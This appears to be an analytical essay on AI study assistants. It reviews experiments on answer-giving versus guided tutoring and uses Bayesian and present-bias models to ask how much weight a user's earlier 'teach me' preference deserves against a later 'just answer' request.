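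That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants could reach three with the assistant's help. This removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the assisted group. In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions first and based the exclusions on that test. The gap shrank, with the assisted group solving 71 percent and the control group 77. The difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7, could have been chance. In the third trial, which used reading comprehension, people who had lost the assistant answered 76 percent of the last three questions correctly and skipped 8 percent, while the control group answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent.

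At the end of the second trial, the researchers asked people how they had used the assistant. The table shows how each group did on the three problems after the assistant was removed.

| How people said they used the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, with no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |

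The four groups had done about equally well on the first test. People who then used the assistant for answers did worse than everyone else, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that hints are safe. Those who said they hadn't used it got no more help than the control group, yet they solved 89 percent of the problems, compared with the control group's 77 percent. The assistant can't have caused that difference if they didn't use it. People who turn down help are probably more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of people who ask for hints.

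Glessmer doubts that skipping problems measures persistence in these trials. Participants earned a flat fee of about $3, and some had just lost an assistant they had been encouraged to use. The control group received the same fee, so pay can't explain the whole difference between the groups, but annoyance at losing the assistant might. Liu and colleagues tested people straight away, so they can't tell whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

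If the effect lasts, each of the student's choices affects later ones. Getting an answer on Monday would make her more likely to give up on Tuesday, so she would have a reason to choose between help and practice once, in advance, instead of each evening. The chess players' rising use of the button is consistent with this explanation, although they could also have pressed it more often out of habit.

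Doing well with help can be a poor guide to doing well alone. In an experiment described in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored by how many of 64 discs they held. Players with AI help finished with an average of 27 discs, compared with 22 for players without it, but the helped group had no reliable advantage in later rounds without AI. Among the helped players, those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse without it. The student could get full marks on a problem sheet and take that as a sign that asking for answers was working.

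### Taking some of the choice away

If learners choose badly, a system could share the choice with them. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five weeks at a high school in China. Students marked the physics problems they had got wrong or found difficult, and AI-written feedback came back on paper the next day. One group had to choose between a hint, an explanation of the concept and more practice problems. Another group only marked the problems, and the system chose the feedback. A third group got no feedback. The study had complete data for 266 students.

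Full control raised exam scores only for the strongest third of students, by 0.38 standard deviations. It also lowered students' ratings of how well they managed their own learning, most clearly in the weakest third. Shared control had no significant effect on either measure. But its estimated gain for the strongest third was 0.31 standard deviations, almost as large, and each group had fewer than thirty such students, so full control isn't clearly better for them. Slightly under half the students in each group used the system at all.

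The interviews help explain these results. Of six students from the middle and bottom thirds, five admitted they had only glanced at the feedback. Students under shared control complained that they never knew what kind of feedback was coming, so they didn't know what to do with it. A remembered preference could cause the same problem. If the assistant sometimes answers a question and sometimes replies with another question, and the student can't tell why, she can't plan her study time around it.

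The strong physics students used their freedom well, while the strong chess players did not. One likely reason is that the physics students couldn't get an instant answer. Their system never solved the problem a student brought to it, and it sent nothing until the next day.

In an earlier experiment at the same school, teachers required students to submit their mistakes, and the system sent back those problems with AI hints. The weakest third improved by 0.67 standard deviations, while the strongest third gained nothing in their exams and reported managing their own learning less well. These figures are rough because each third had about forty students, but they suggest that guidance can help struggling students and hinder those who already have good habits.

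Another way to limit help is to delay it. In Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani proposes making students wait, perhaps for 30 seconds, before they see a hint, or capping the number of requests in a session. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested a much longer delay. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook before a test. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some got the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes, and some had only the text.

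Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those who had only the text. The delayed group scored 0.13 above the text-only group, a difference that could have been chance. The researchers had predicted that the delay would help, but the delayed group scored 0.21 below the group that had the tutor throughout, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066). The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the delay didn't help than that it did harm.

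Students with free access read for nearly six minutes before their first question, then asked more as they went along. The delayed group sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor opened, perhaps because their confusion had built up. When the researchers asked how long someone should read before turning to the tutor, the average answer was about 16 minutes. The delayed group came closer to following that advice, but it didn't help them. So a student who sets her own rule for when the assistant may help could choose a bad one.

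The Berlin students had little opportunity to take the shortcut that hurt the chess players, because the tutor was explaining a text they were trying to understand and they had no exercises for it to solve. Fischer and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students practised with GPT-4 and then took an exam without it. Ordinary access lowered their exam scores, but the harm disappeared when the researchers instructed the model to encourage engagement instead of giving answers. That version is close to a "teach me" setting that stays on, except that the researchers chose it for the students.

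### When the answer teaches

Most of these results fit the idea that a learner who works less learns less. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. In the study, 2,238 adults took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles for them, while others practised alone or not at all. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

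People who had practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those who had practised alone, and said they had made less effort. They still wrote better letters in the final test, by 0.38 standard deviations, and again the next day. Those who had practised alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised.

In a second experiment, practice with the tool led to slightly higher scores than feedback from professional editors. In a third, people who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten, without practising, improved as much as people who used the tool. The researchers conclude that the AI taught by example. A good letter gives readers an example of "less is more", which the lesson alone may not.

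GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters. The improvement looked smaller when people had to pick which of two applicants to interview. They chose writers who had practised with AI 54 percent of the time and writers who had practised alone 50 percent of the time. Participants used the tool only once, so the experiments can't show whether they would have relied on it more by the twelfth week, as the chess players did with their button.

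Lira and colleagues caution that maths and programming may be different, because a final answer often doesn't reveal how anyone reached it. Everything that makes a cover letter good is visible in the letter, but the statistics student can't see from 2.24 alone that the solution involved squaring distances and dividing by four. If the assistant gives her the full working, she has something closer to the model letter, and she may learn from it. How much she learns from "just answer" can therefore depend on how much of the solution comes with the answer.

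*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of contrary evidence. It examined 14,637 replies that an assistant gave to 203 students in an introductory university course on AI. Each reply was graded on a five-step scale, from no real help, through prompting, hinting and explaining, to a complete solution. Adding each student's average level of help to a model predicting scores on three exams taken without AI explained only one to two percentage points more of the differences in scores, and none of these improvements was statistically significant. Students who received more help tended to score slightly higher on two exams and slightly lower on the third.

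This might mean that the level of help doesn't matter much, but the course was a poor test of that. The assistant, GPT-4o-mini with no instructions about teaching, solved the task in 55 percent of its replies and explained an approach in another 40 percent. Only 43 replies were hints. The researchers couldn't compare students who regularly received hints with students who received solutions, because the first group didn't exist. Their prediction also already included the kinds of requests each student made, which partly determine how much help the assistant gives. The study more strongly supports earlier evidence that assistants explain and solve unless someone asks them to teach.

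### From a help button to a remembered sentence

These studies all compare ways of giving or controlling help. None tests an assistant that remembers that a user wants to learn, so using them to argue for such an assistant involves several guesses.

The chess players who learned most had no way to reveal the best move. The student can type "just give me the answer," and under OpenAI's rules a model should normally comply. A stored preference would change what the assistant does before she asks, but it wouldn't stop her from getting the answer. The difference between 64 and 30 percent is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help her. The puzzle experiment is a closer match because it slightly discouraged the use of help without removing it, but its results were weak.

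The best argument for carrying the preference over is that the players showed restraint in the first week but had lost it by the twelfth. A student who has to select study mode every evening needs that restraint in December as much as in September, while a saved preference would still be in place. But she could also override the saved preference more often as the weeks go by. A system that infers preferences from behaviour might then record "prefers quick answers" as though she had said so herself.

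The experiments also didn't test what happens when someone at work urgently needs an answer and gets a question instead. The researchers had no reason to, since every game on the chess app was practice. They could measure only what happens when people who are trying to learn get answers too easily, so the studies can't show whether the benefit of guidance, however large, outweighs the harm of giving it to someone who just needs the answer.

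The chess app also had the advantage of having the best move available for each position, and it gave alerts only where they mattered. A note that a student "prefers to be taught" doesn't identify which exercises are hard but within the student's reach. The Berlin trial gives little reason to expect much from a rule that withholds help regardless of what the learner needs.

Most of the trials lasted about an hour or less, so they may miss harm that builds up slowly. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports on research that tracked students before and after they began using AI. Six months after they started, their homework scores had risen by 18 percent and their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. The full drop in entrance exam scores, 18 to 24 percent, took about two years to appear. The comparison assumes that students who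 took up AI would otherwise have progressed like those who hadn't yet. If that assumption holds, a one-day follow-up like the one in the writing experiments is too short to rule out harm.

The chess survey is the closest evidence on whether learners want someone to make this choice for them in advance. But the players who picked "no tips" had already seen how they used the button over twelve weeks, whereas the statistics student was just starting her course when she asked, in September, to be taught.

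## Do users know whether they want to learn?

The statistics student typed "teach me" in September, before she had faced a hard exercise with the answer one message away. A stored preference is only as reliable as the statement it is based on, and hers could mislead an assistant in three ways. She may be wrong about which kind of help teaches her. She may want both to learn and to get the answer, on the same exercise and within the same hour. Or she may have asked to be taught because good students are supposed to.

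### Students misjudge what teaches them

In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues published an experiment with physics students at Harvard. One group heard a lecture while another worked through the same material in an active class, and the groups swapped for a later class. After each class the students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a test of twelve multiple-choice questions. They scored higher after the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated", meaning that when one was high the other tended to be low.

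*Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*, a post from the Australian National University, summarises three reasons the researchers suggested: lectures flow smoothly while active classes are messy, beginners are poor judges of their own learning, and students may not realise that learning often feels like struggling with something hard. A worked solution on a screen is at least as smooth as a lecture. The student can follow every line from the five waiting times to 2.24 and easily mistake that for being able to write them.

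Results from other classrooms are mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* compared existing courses and found that 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77 percent in classes with little. This fits the Harvard result, although the courses may have differed in other ways. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they had learned more from the active session. The paper suggests that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning, or that the subject matter made the difference.

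Experience may matter too. Boise State University's summary of the Harvard experiment notes that the students had little experience of classes built around their participation. Deslauriers says that course evaluations rose in the Harvard courses his team converted to active learning. If that is typical, "teach me" means more from someone who has spent a term being taught this way. The statistics student was guessing when she said it, because she was only starting her course.

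Students misjudge help from AI too. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which reports the maths experiment mentioned earlier, studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, some with a version that gave hints, and some with only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chat scored 48 percent higher than the books-only classes in practice, but 17 percent lower in the closed-book exam that followed.

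The researchers then asked the students how much they had learned and how well they thought they had done. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports no reliable difference in the answers between students who had used the ordinary chat and students who had used no AI. The students who had used the chat gave no sign of having noticed a loss, whereas some of the chess players knew that their button wasn't helping them.

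The students who got hints also misjudged how much they had learned. They thought they had done better in the exam than the books-only classes, but they had not, and they rated their practice as more useful. Their practice scores had been 127 percent higher than those of the books-only classes. A plausible explanation is that students in both AI groups judged their learning by how well practice had gone, confusing performance with learning as Bjork and Bjork describe. So a user who asks for guidance and gets it may also overrate how much it helped.

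The survey estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small drop in how much the ordinary-chat students felt they had learned, and the question covered the whole class session, including the teacher's opening review of the topic. The researchers also assigned AI access by class, so students couldn't compare their own results with and without it. The model was also old, and it was right only about half the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" Students would do better in practice with current models. If success in practice is what misleads students, a more accurate assistant could leave them more overconfident, though this experiment can't test that.

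A user's misjudgement matters most after the preference has been stored. A student who spends a slow, irritating evening answering guiding questions may conclude that they don't work for her and delete "prefers to be taught" just when it is helping her. A system that learns from ratings could make the same mistake if she rates those replies poorly. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a set of conversations where students had rated individual replies, satisfaction didn't track how well an exchange served its teaching purpose.

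### Wanting to learn and wanting the answer

Researchers who study how learners ask for help distinguish instrumental from executive help-seeking. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (Ibitoye and Popoola, 2026) explains the distinction, following Karabenick and Berger. In instrumental help-seeking, a learner asks for the least help needed to go on reasoning alone. In executive help-seeking, the learner hands over the task and the thinking that goes with it. The student with the five waiting times might make an instrumental request, such as "why do my differences add up to zero?", or an executive one, such as "what's the standard deviation of these?" Her request for a spreadsheet formula in November is also executive, and that's fine because she doesn't want to do that work herself.

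The same student makes some requests to learn and others to get the answer, and the wording doesn't always show which kind a request is. If she has worked through a problem as far as dividing 20 by 4 and asks for the square root of 5, she is asking for just a number, but that is the least help she needs. If she asks for a step-by-step explanation and copies it onto her problem sheet, she has had the assistant do the task, even though her request sounded as if she wanted to learn.

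People also change their minds partway through a session. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) examines students learning to write proofs with an AI system. Two coders sorted the chat sessions by whether the student was seeking help or answers. The researchers recognised that a student could start by seeking help and then request the answer, or request the answer first and then engage with the explanation. A saved note such as "prefers to be taught" would be wrong for part of either session.

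Many students seem to want this sort of mixture from the start. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 secondary school pupils in China about AI maths tutors and asked what a tutor should do if it could detect that a pupil was stuck. About half (52.4 percent) wanted small hints first and then gradually more help, and 24.2 percent wanted help only when they asked for it. Only 13.9 percent said that, when stuck, they would most like the tutor to ask what they hadn't understood. Read literally, the student's own sentence, "teach me, don't *just* give me the answer", also leaves room for the answer, provided something else comes with it.

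In the writing experiments by Lira and colleagues, people learned from a finished letter that showed the principles at work. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, looked for signs of learning among people who mostly hadn't come to learn. They analysed 128,569 conversations about coding and writing from three public collections and labelled every message by how much thinking it showed. At the deepest level, which they call constructive engagement, the user tests, revises or extends an idea, for example when a programmer suggests a reason for an error and asks whether it is right.

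Constructive engagement appeared in 4.9 percent of user messages. It was 2.5 to 12.8 percentage points more common, depending on the collection and the task, when users had presented the conversation as a chance to learn, but it also appeared when they hadn't. It was more common in coding than in writing, perhaps because programmers have to think about why a program fails to run, while writers can accept a new draft without comment.

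Chen and colleagues then looked at conversations in which the assistant had offered some scaffolding, and compared which forms of it were associated with more constructive messages. Where the assistant explained things, the share of such messages was 6.7 percentage points higher in conversations framed as learning and 3.0 points higher in the rest. For feedback on something the user had said or made, the differences were 14.7 and 6.7 points. Hints had a smaller positive association. Questions from the assistant were associated with little or no increase, and in conversations framed as learning they tended to be associated with a lower share.

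This finding raises doubts about learning modes, which rely heavily on questions, but it doesn't prove that questions put people off. An assistant may question users who have told it very little, and it can give feedback only to users who have already done some work. The researchers measured engagement but didn't test what users remembered. The study does suggest that learning and getting an answer aren't strict opposites. Someone who wants a bug fixed may also want to know what caused it, and an assistant can fix it and explain the cause. But when an exercise is meant for practice, even a full explanation takes away the student's chance to find the answer herself first.

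### What people say and what they then do

In a survey by Li and colleagues, most pupils said they wanted to do their own thinking. Asked what they would want when stuck, 65.6 percent chose hints and 3.0 percent chose the correct answer. In their own words, 54.9 percent wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly.

There are reasons to discount those figures. The survey was anonymous, but the pupils heard about it through their teachers. The most popular option, "Give me some hints so I can continue thinking", included a justification that few people would object to. The researchers also didn't observe what the same pupils did when an answer was available.

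Students don't always give the respectable reply, though. In the survey of programming courses reported in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 68 percent of students preferred direct help to indirect scaffolding, while 62 percent of educators preferred scaffolding. The 3 percent and 68 percent figures come from different students, who were studying different subjects and were offered different choices. "Direct help" with a program may also include an explanation, so it is easier to admit to wanting than a bare answer. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the response to any one question, on a form or in an account set-up, as a measurement of what people want.

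*Regulating the AI Tutor* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026) compared stated goals with behaviour for 98 German pupils aged 14 and 15. It is closely related to the study described earlier, in which pupils' requests matched their goals no better than chance. Before chatting with an AI tutor, the pupils could tick any of eight goals. Between 70 and 83 percent ticked each of the main learning goals, such as step-by-step examples, explanations of concepts and having their understanding checked. Only 11.8 percent ticked "just give me the final solutions".

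As a group, the pupils behaved roughly as they had said they would. On average, three quarters of their requests for help were instrumental. But the learning goals a pupil had ticked didn't predict what that pupil asked for. For example, around 70 percent had wanted the tutor to check their understanding, but only 16 percent of requests were for checks, and more than half the pupils who asked for help never requested one.

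"Final solutions" was the least respectable goal pupils could tick, and the only one that predicted their behaviour. Pupils who ticked it made executive requests 46.4 percent of the time, compared with 19.2 percent for the others. That comparison rests on about ten pupils, and the figures come from a language model's labels that human experts had not finished checking. The result is still plausible, because a goal that nearly everyone ticks can't distinguish one pupil from another, while a pupil who admits to wanting the solutions has no obvious reason to pretend.

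What users do depends on the tool and on how their course uses it, so an assistant should not simply ignore what they say and go by their behaviour. In the conversations that Kobler and colleagues analysed, students used optional tools mostly around exam deadlines. When the assistant was built into a course, they often pasted in assignment questions to get solutions. The courses differed as well as the tools, so the students or the assignments might explain some of the difference in behaviour.

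The Turkish experiment avoids that problem because the researchers assigned the tools at random. Bastani and colleagues sorted the first message each student sent about each problem by type. With the ordinary chat, 25 to 36 percent of these messages in every session just asked for the answer. With the hint-giving version, such messages made up 6 percent in the first session and then dropped out of the three most common types. By the fourth session, the most common first message was the student's own attempt at an answer. Part of the change came from a ready-made phrase, used by many students, that asked for help working out the problem. Even so, similar students at the same school appeared to want answers or to want to learn depending on which tool they were given. An assistant that infers from a history of quick answers that a user prefers them may therefore be recording the effect of how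 it has responded.

None of these studies did what would be ideal, which is to ask people which kind of help they wanted, offer them a choice of modes and see which they picked. The closest on choice of mode alone is *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 12,060 conversations in three computer science courses in spring 2024. The assistant had a general mode, a practice mode and a homework mode that gave hints instead of answers. Students held 53.79 percent of their conversations in homework mode, and the introductory course accounted for 68.40 percent of those.

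Students used the guided homework mode more than half the time, but not always because they wanted hints. The system compared their questions with the stored homework and advised them to switch to this mode if they tried to get homework answers in another. Opening the homework documents also put students in homework mode, so some may have been choosing the assignment rather than the hints. The researchers suggest that beginners may be more willing to accept an approach that encourages thinking, but add that the introductory homework may simply have been hard.

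In a sample of the same students' conversations where the assistant had asked a follow-up question, students in the two more advanced courses ignored about 70 percent of these questions. Students in the introductory course answered about 46 percent. This is limited evidence that students who use a guiding mode, or an assistant that asks questions, don't always want to be questioned.

### How much should one "teach me" count?

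An assistant can't know what the student wants, but it can estimate it, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Let G mean that the user wants guidance on the request she is making now, and A that she wants the answer. Let s be a statement such as "teach me". Then

P(G | s) = P(s | G) P(G) / [P(s | G) P(G) + P(s | A) P(A)].

P(G) is the estimated probability that the user wants guidance, before taking the statement into account, and P(G | s) is the estimate afterwards. P(s | G) is how often people who want guidance make the statement, and P(s | A) is how often people who want the answer make it. The more those last two numbers differ, the more the statement should change the estimate.

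The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose users want guidance on 30 percent of requests, which is close to the 32 percent of conversations that users framed as learning in the study by Chen and colleagues, though those covered only coding and writing. Most people who want guidance never say so, so suppose 20 percent of them say "teach me" unprompted in the middle of a problem. People who want the answer have almost no reason to say this, so suppose 1 percent of them do.

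In the second case, she ticked a "teach me" box while setting up her account. Ticking the box is easy and makes a good impression, so I assume it is ticked for 85 percent of the requests where users want guidance and for 60 percent of those where they want the answer. The table shows both cases for 1,000 requests.

| | "Teach me" said during a problem | "Teach me" ticked at set-up |
|---|---|---|
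| Among 300 requests where the user wants guidance | 60 | 255 |
| Among 700 requests where the user wants the answer | 7 | 420 |
| Requests that come with the statement | 67 | 675 |
| Chance that the user wants guidance | 60 / 67 = 90% | 255 / 675 = 38% |

The same two words raise the estimate from 30 to 90 percent in one case and from 30 to 38 percent in the other. After the tick, the user probably still wants the answer, so an assistant that responded to every request with a guiding question would usually be wrong.

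The tick is weak evidence of what a user wants, partly because people tick the box to seem respectable, whether or not they mean it. The same user also wants guidance on some requests and answers on others. The student has one account, so her tick applies both to her evening homework and to the formula she needs at work. If every user wanted guidance on the same share of requests, the box would be ticked equally often for both kinds of request, and the assistant couldn't use it to tell which kind the current one was.

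An empty box can be more informative. In this example, the box is empty for 45 of the requests where users want guidance and 280 of those where they want the answer, so the estimated chance that a user wants guidance falls from 30 percent to 14. This matches the result for the German pupils, whose unpopular choice was the only one that predicted anything. But an empty box is informative only if people read the form, because someone who skips the page also leaves it empty, whatever kind of help she wants.

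The 90 percent estimate is fragile too. It drops to 74 percent if 3 percent of people who want the answer, rather than 1 percent, say "teach me" during a problem. That could happen if the phrase became a common way to get longer explanations, or if students pasted it from a list of recommended prompts.

Bayes' rule also estimates only what the user wants, so it can't correct for her mistakes about what will teach her. Many of the Turkish students with the ordinary chat asked for the answer and presumably wanted it. An assistant with a perfect estimate of what they wanted would have given it to them, and they would probably still have done worse in the exam without noticing.

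## Should an earlier "teach me" bind a later "just answer"?

Suppose that in November, after working on a hard exercise for ten minutes, the student types "just give me the answer" and means it. Anyone who thinks the assistant should hesitate has to explain why her September wish to be taught still counts now that she wants the opposite.

When a user asks to be taught and later asks for just the answer, the usual explanation is that she has lapsed. In *Why AI Guidelines Aren't Enough*, Requarth reports an observation by Clay Shirky, a colleague at New York University, that the same student swings between thoughtful and lazy uses of AI, sometimes within a day. Shirky finds that giving up easy shortcuts is as hard as sticking to a workout routine. People who join a gym in January and stop going in February usually haven't learned anything new about exercise, and the user may likewise have no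 new reason to prefer the answer.

### A small obstacle and what it costs

Economists describe such lapses as present bias, which means giving immediate costs and benefits more weight than one would give them when planning ahead. Suppose the exercise costs the student 6 units of effort on the night and brings 10 units of benefit later, in understanding and in the exam. Taking the answer costs nothing and brings nothing. She counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. When she plans her week on Sunday, the effort and the benefit both lie ahead, so she halves both:

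0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2.

That beats the 0 she would get from taking the answer, so she plans to learn. On Tuesday the effort is immediate and only the benefit is still to come:

−6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1.

Now 0 is better, and she asks for the answer, although nothing about the exercise has changed since Sunday.

Foreseeing the problem doesn't solve it, and can lead to a worse choice. Collins, in *Commitment*, describes someone choosing between an OK film today (worth 6), a good one next week (10) and a great one in two weeks (16). She halves the value of anything that isn't immediate, so today the great film looks best, at 8. But she can predict that next week she will take the good film, which will then be worth its full 10. That leaves her choosing between 6 today and 5 for next week's film, so she settles for the OK one. If she hadn't foreseen this, she would have waited and at least seen the good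 film. Similarly, a student who expects to give in at the third exercise may not start the problem sheet at all.

Both of them need a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes a later tempting choice harder or impossible. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with the most famous one, from the *Odyssey*. Circe tells Ulysses to plug his crew's ears with wax and have them tie him up, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster, who named a 1979 book after the episode, holds that deciding to resist isn't enough and that Ulysses has to do something that changes his later options. By that standard, what the student said in September doesn't bind her if the assistant drops it as soon as she asks for the answer.

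Forbidding her to switch would be absurd, but a small obstacle might help. Let k be the effort of overriding the stored wish, perhaps the bother of reading a reminder and asking again. With k = 2, taking the answer on Tuesday is worth −2 and learning is still worth −1, so she carries on. If the exercise brings a later benefit of only 4, learning is worth −6 + 2 = −4 that night, so she takes the answer at −2. She would have wanted that on Sunday too, since 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1 is also worse than 0.

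The table shows what she does at several levels of benefit, with the effort fixed at 6.

| Later benefit | Her plan on Sunday | Tuesday, no obstacle | Tuesday, k = 2 | Tuesday, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| 7 | Learn | Answer | Answer | Learn |
| 10 | Learn | Answer | Learn | Learn |
| 14 | Learn | Learn | Learn | Learn |

With an obstacle of 3, she follows her plan in every row. Let b be the later benefit, c the effort, k the obstacle and β the weight she gives to anything that isn't immediate. Her plan is to learn when b > c. On the night, she learns when βb + k > c. In general, the two conditions are the same when k = (1 − β)c, which here is 0.5 × 6 = 3. Nobody has to tell the assistant which exercises are worth doing, because she decides that herself when she chooses whether to get past the obstacle.

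But the right obstacle depends on how much effort an exercise takes, so a fixed one suits only exercises of one difficulty. Suppose k stays at 3, so that skipping any exercise is worth −3 to her. A fortieth square root that takes 2 units of effort and teaches her nothing is worth −2, so she does it. A demanding exercise that takes 12 units and brings a later benefit of 14 is worth −5 to her that night, so she skips it, even though she would learn from it.

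The obstacle also makes things harder for her when she is right to switch. In the first row, taking the answer saves her 6 units of effort and forgoes 4 of benefit, and an obstacle of 2 cancels that net gain of 2. But preventing a lapse on the exercise worth 10 gains her 4. If her requests for answers were a mixture of those two kinds, an obstacle of 2 would leave her better off overall only if more than a third of them were lapses. When she has ten minutes to produce a spreadsheet at work, far fewer than a third would be, and a one-minute reminder would take a tenth of her time.

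George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied impulsiveness since the 1970s, thinks that simple models of this kind leave out how people control themselves. In *"Eyes open" self-control*, he argues that people can treat a present choice as a prediction of their later ones, and so hold themselves to a plan without outside help. Suppose the student believes that whatever she does tonight she will also do tomorrow. Learning tonight is still worth −1, but tomorrow's exercise is worth 2 as seen from tonight, so the two together are worth 1, and she carries on even with no obstacle to giving up. A remembered wish could help her just by reminding her that tonight's exercise belongs to a longer plan.

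### Why an unused answer can still cost her

In the present-bias model, an answer the user turns down does her no harm. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) drops that assumption. It models a junior researcher who can delegate work to an AI agent, and shows that she may be worse off with access to the agent even if she never uses it.

In each period the researcher picks a short-term project, which pays 1 straight away if it succeeds, or a long-term project, which pays more but only in the next period. She starts with low skill. AI raises her chance of success, but she learns only by working without it, and once skilled she has no use for it. If a project pays r₀ now and r₁ next period, its value to her is

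r₀ − α(τ − r₀)² + δr₁.

Here δ is the weight she gives to the next period, and τ is the highest expected payoff she could get immediately. The middle term is the effort of resisting temptation. It grows with the square of the gap between τ and the immediate payoff she accepts, and α measures the severity of her self-control problem.

If α is zero, the middle term vanishes and access to AI can't hurt her, because she uses the agent only if that leaves her better off over time, and otherwise her payoffs are the same as if it didn't exist. Even a researcher who cares little about later periods, delegates everything and never becomes skilled has chosen correctly by her own standards. So an assistant can't tell from a long run of "just answer" requests that something has gone wrong.

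If α is above zero, AI raises τ, and resisting it leaves her worse off whether or not she gives in. Suppose she succeeds half the time alone and 90 percent of the time with AI, α is 1, and a successful long-term project is worth 2 after discounting. The table shows the value of each project if she does it herself.

| Project, done without AI | AI doesn't exist | AI is available but she doesn't use it |
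|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.4² = 0.34 |
| Long-term | 1.00 − 0.5² = 0.75 | 1.00 − 0.9² = 0.19 |

Without AI, the researcher chooses the long-term project. Once AI is available, a very patient researcher still turns it down to become skilled, but she now prefers the short-term project, and both projects are worth less to her than before. Fudenberg and Levine call this switch "reversal". In what they call "blowing off", a researcher sticks with the long-term project but has AI do it, so she learns nothing. In "discouragement", she drops the long-term project and has AI do the short-term one.

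Their fourth effect, encouragement, has the opposite result. Skilled work brings the temptation of a short-term project that is certain to succeed, and this can make a researcher prefer to stay unskilled. AI brings a similar temptation to unskilled work, so she may decide to learn after all. She ends up more skilled but less well off, because AI has made unskilled work worse for her without improving skilled work.

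The reversal depends on the squared term in the cost of resisting. If that cost grew only in proportion to the gap, AI would lower the value of both unassisted projects by the same amount, and their order would stay the same. The paper is also purely theoretical and treats AI as doing work for people. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that a well-designed AI tutor can improve exam results, an effect their model can't capture.

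Still, in this model an obstacle can spare the student the effort of resisting AI, a benefit that the present-bias model leaves out. Suppose an obstacle in the example reduced the immediate payoff of using AI by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than she could do alone. Her own projects would return to 0.50 and 0.75. She would never use AI and incur the reduction, and she would no longer have to spend effort resisting. She has to know about the obstacle before she sits down, because a reminder that surprises her after she has asked for the answer comes too late to spare her that effort.

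### Which of her wishes is the real one?

These models mostly judge the student's choices by what she would want when planning. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, make the same judgement explicitly. In their example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach.

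Their model of online platforms divides each user into an impulsive self, which keeps going as long as the next item appeals to it, and a forward-looking self, which decides whenever the impulsive one isn't engaged. Let v be the average value of an item to the forward-looking self, W the value of spending the time elsewhere, q the chance after each item that this self still wants more, and p the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. A session then has an expected length of

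1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items, and its expected value to the forward-looking self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.8. If nothing hooks the user (p = 0), she views 5 items and gains 2.5. If p rises to 0.6, she views 6.5 items but gains only 1. If she had viewed 6.5 items because she stayed interested longer, she would have gained 3.25. The platform records 6.5 items in both cases, so it can mistake a hooked user for an interested one. An assistant that counts a student's requests for answers and infers that she prefers answers may be making the same mistake.

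But Kleinberg and colleagues add that a host who refills a bowl of salad does no harm, and giving someone a spreadsheet formula at work is similarly harmless. They also suggest a break in the session as a gentler remedy than a charge. A break makes little difference to someone who still wants to continue, but it gives someone continuing out of habit a chance to stop. A student who has to pause before seeing a solution might likewise notice that she had wanted to find it herself. If she still asks for the solution after the pause, her second request is better evidence of what she wants than her first.

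All of this assumes that the assistant should satisfy the user's forward-looking self. Kleinberg and colleagues call that self's preferences the "actual" ones, but they present this as a perspective they have adopted, and their model can't confirm it. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) raises the problem by asking graduate students how the shipmates in the *Odyssey* know which Ulysses to trust.

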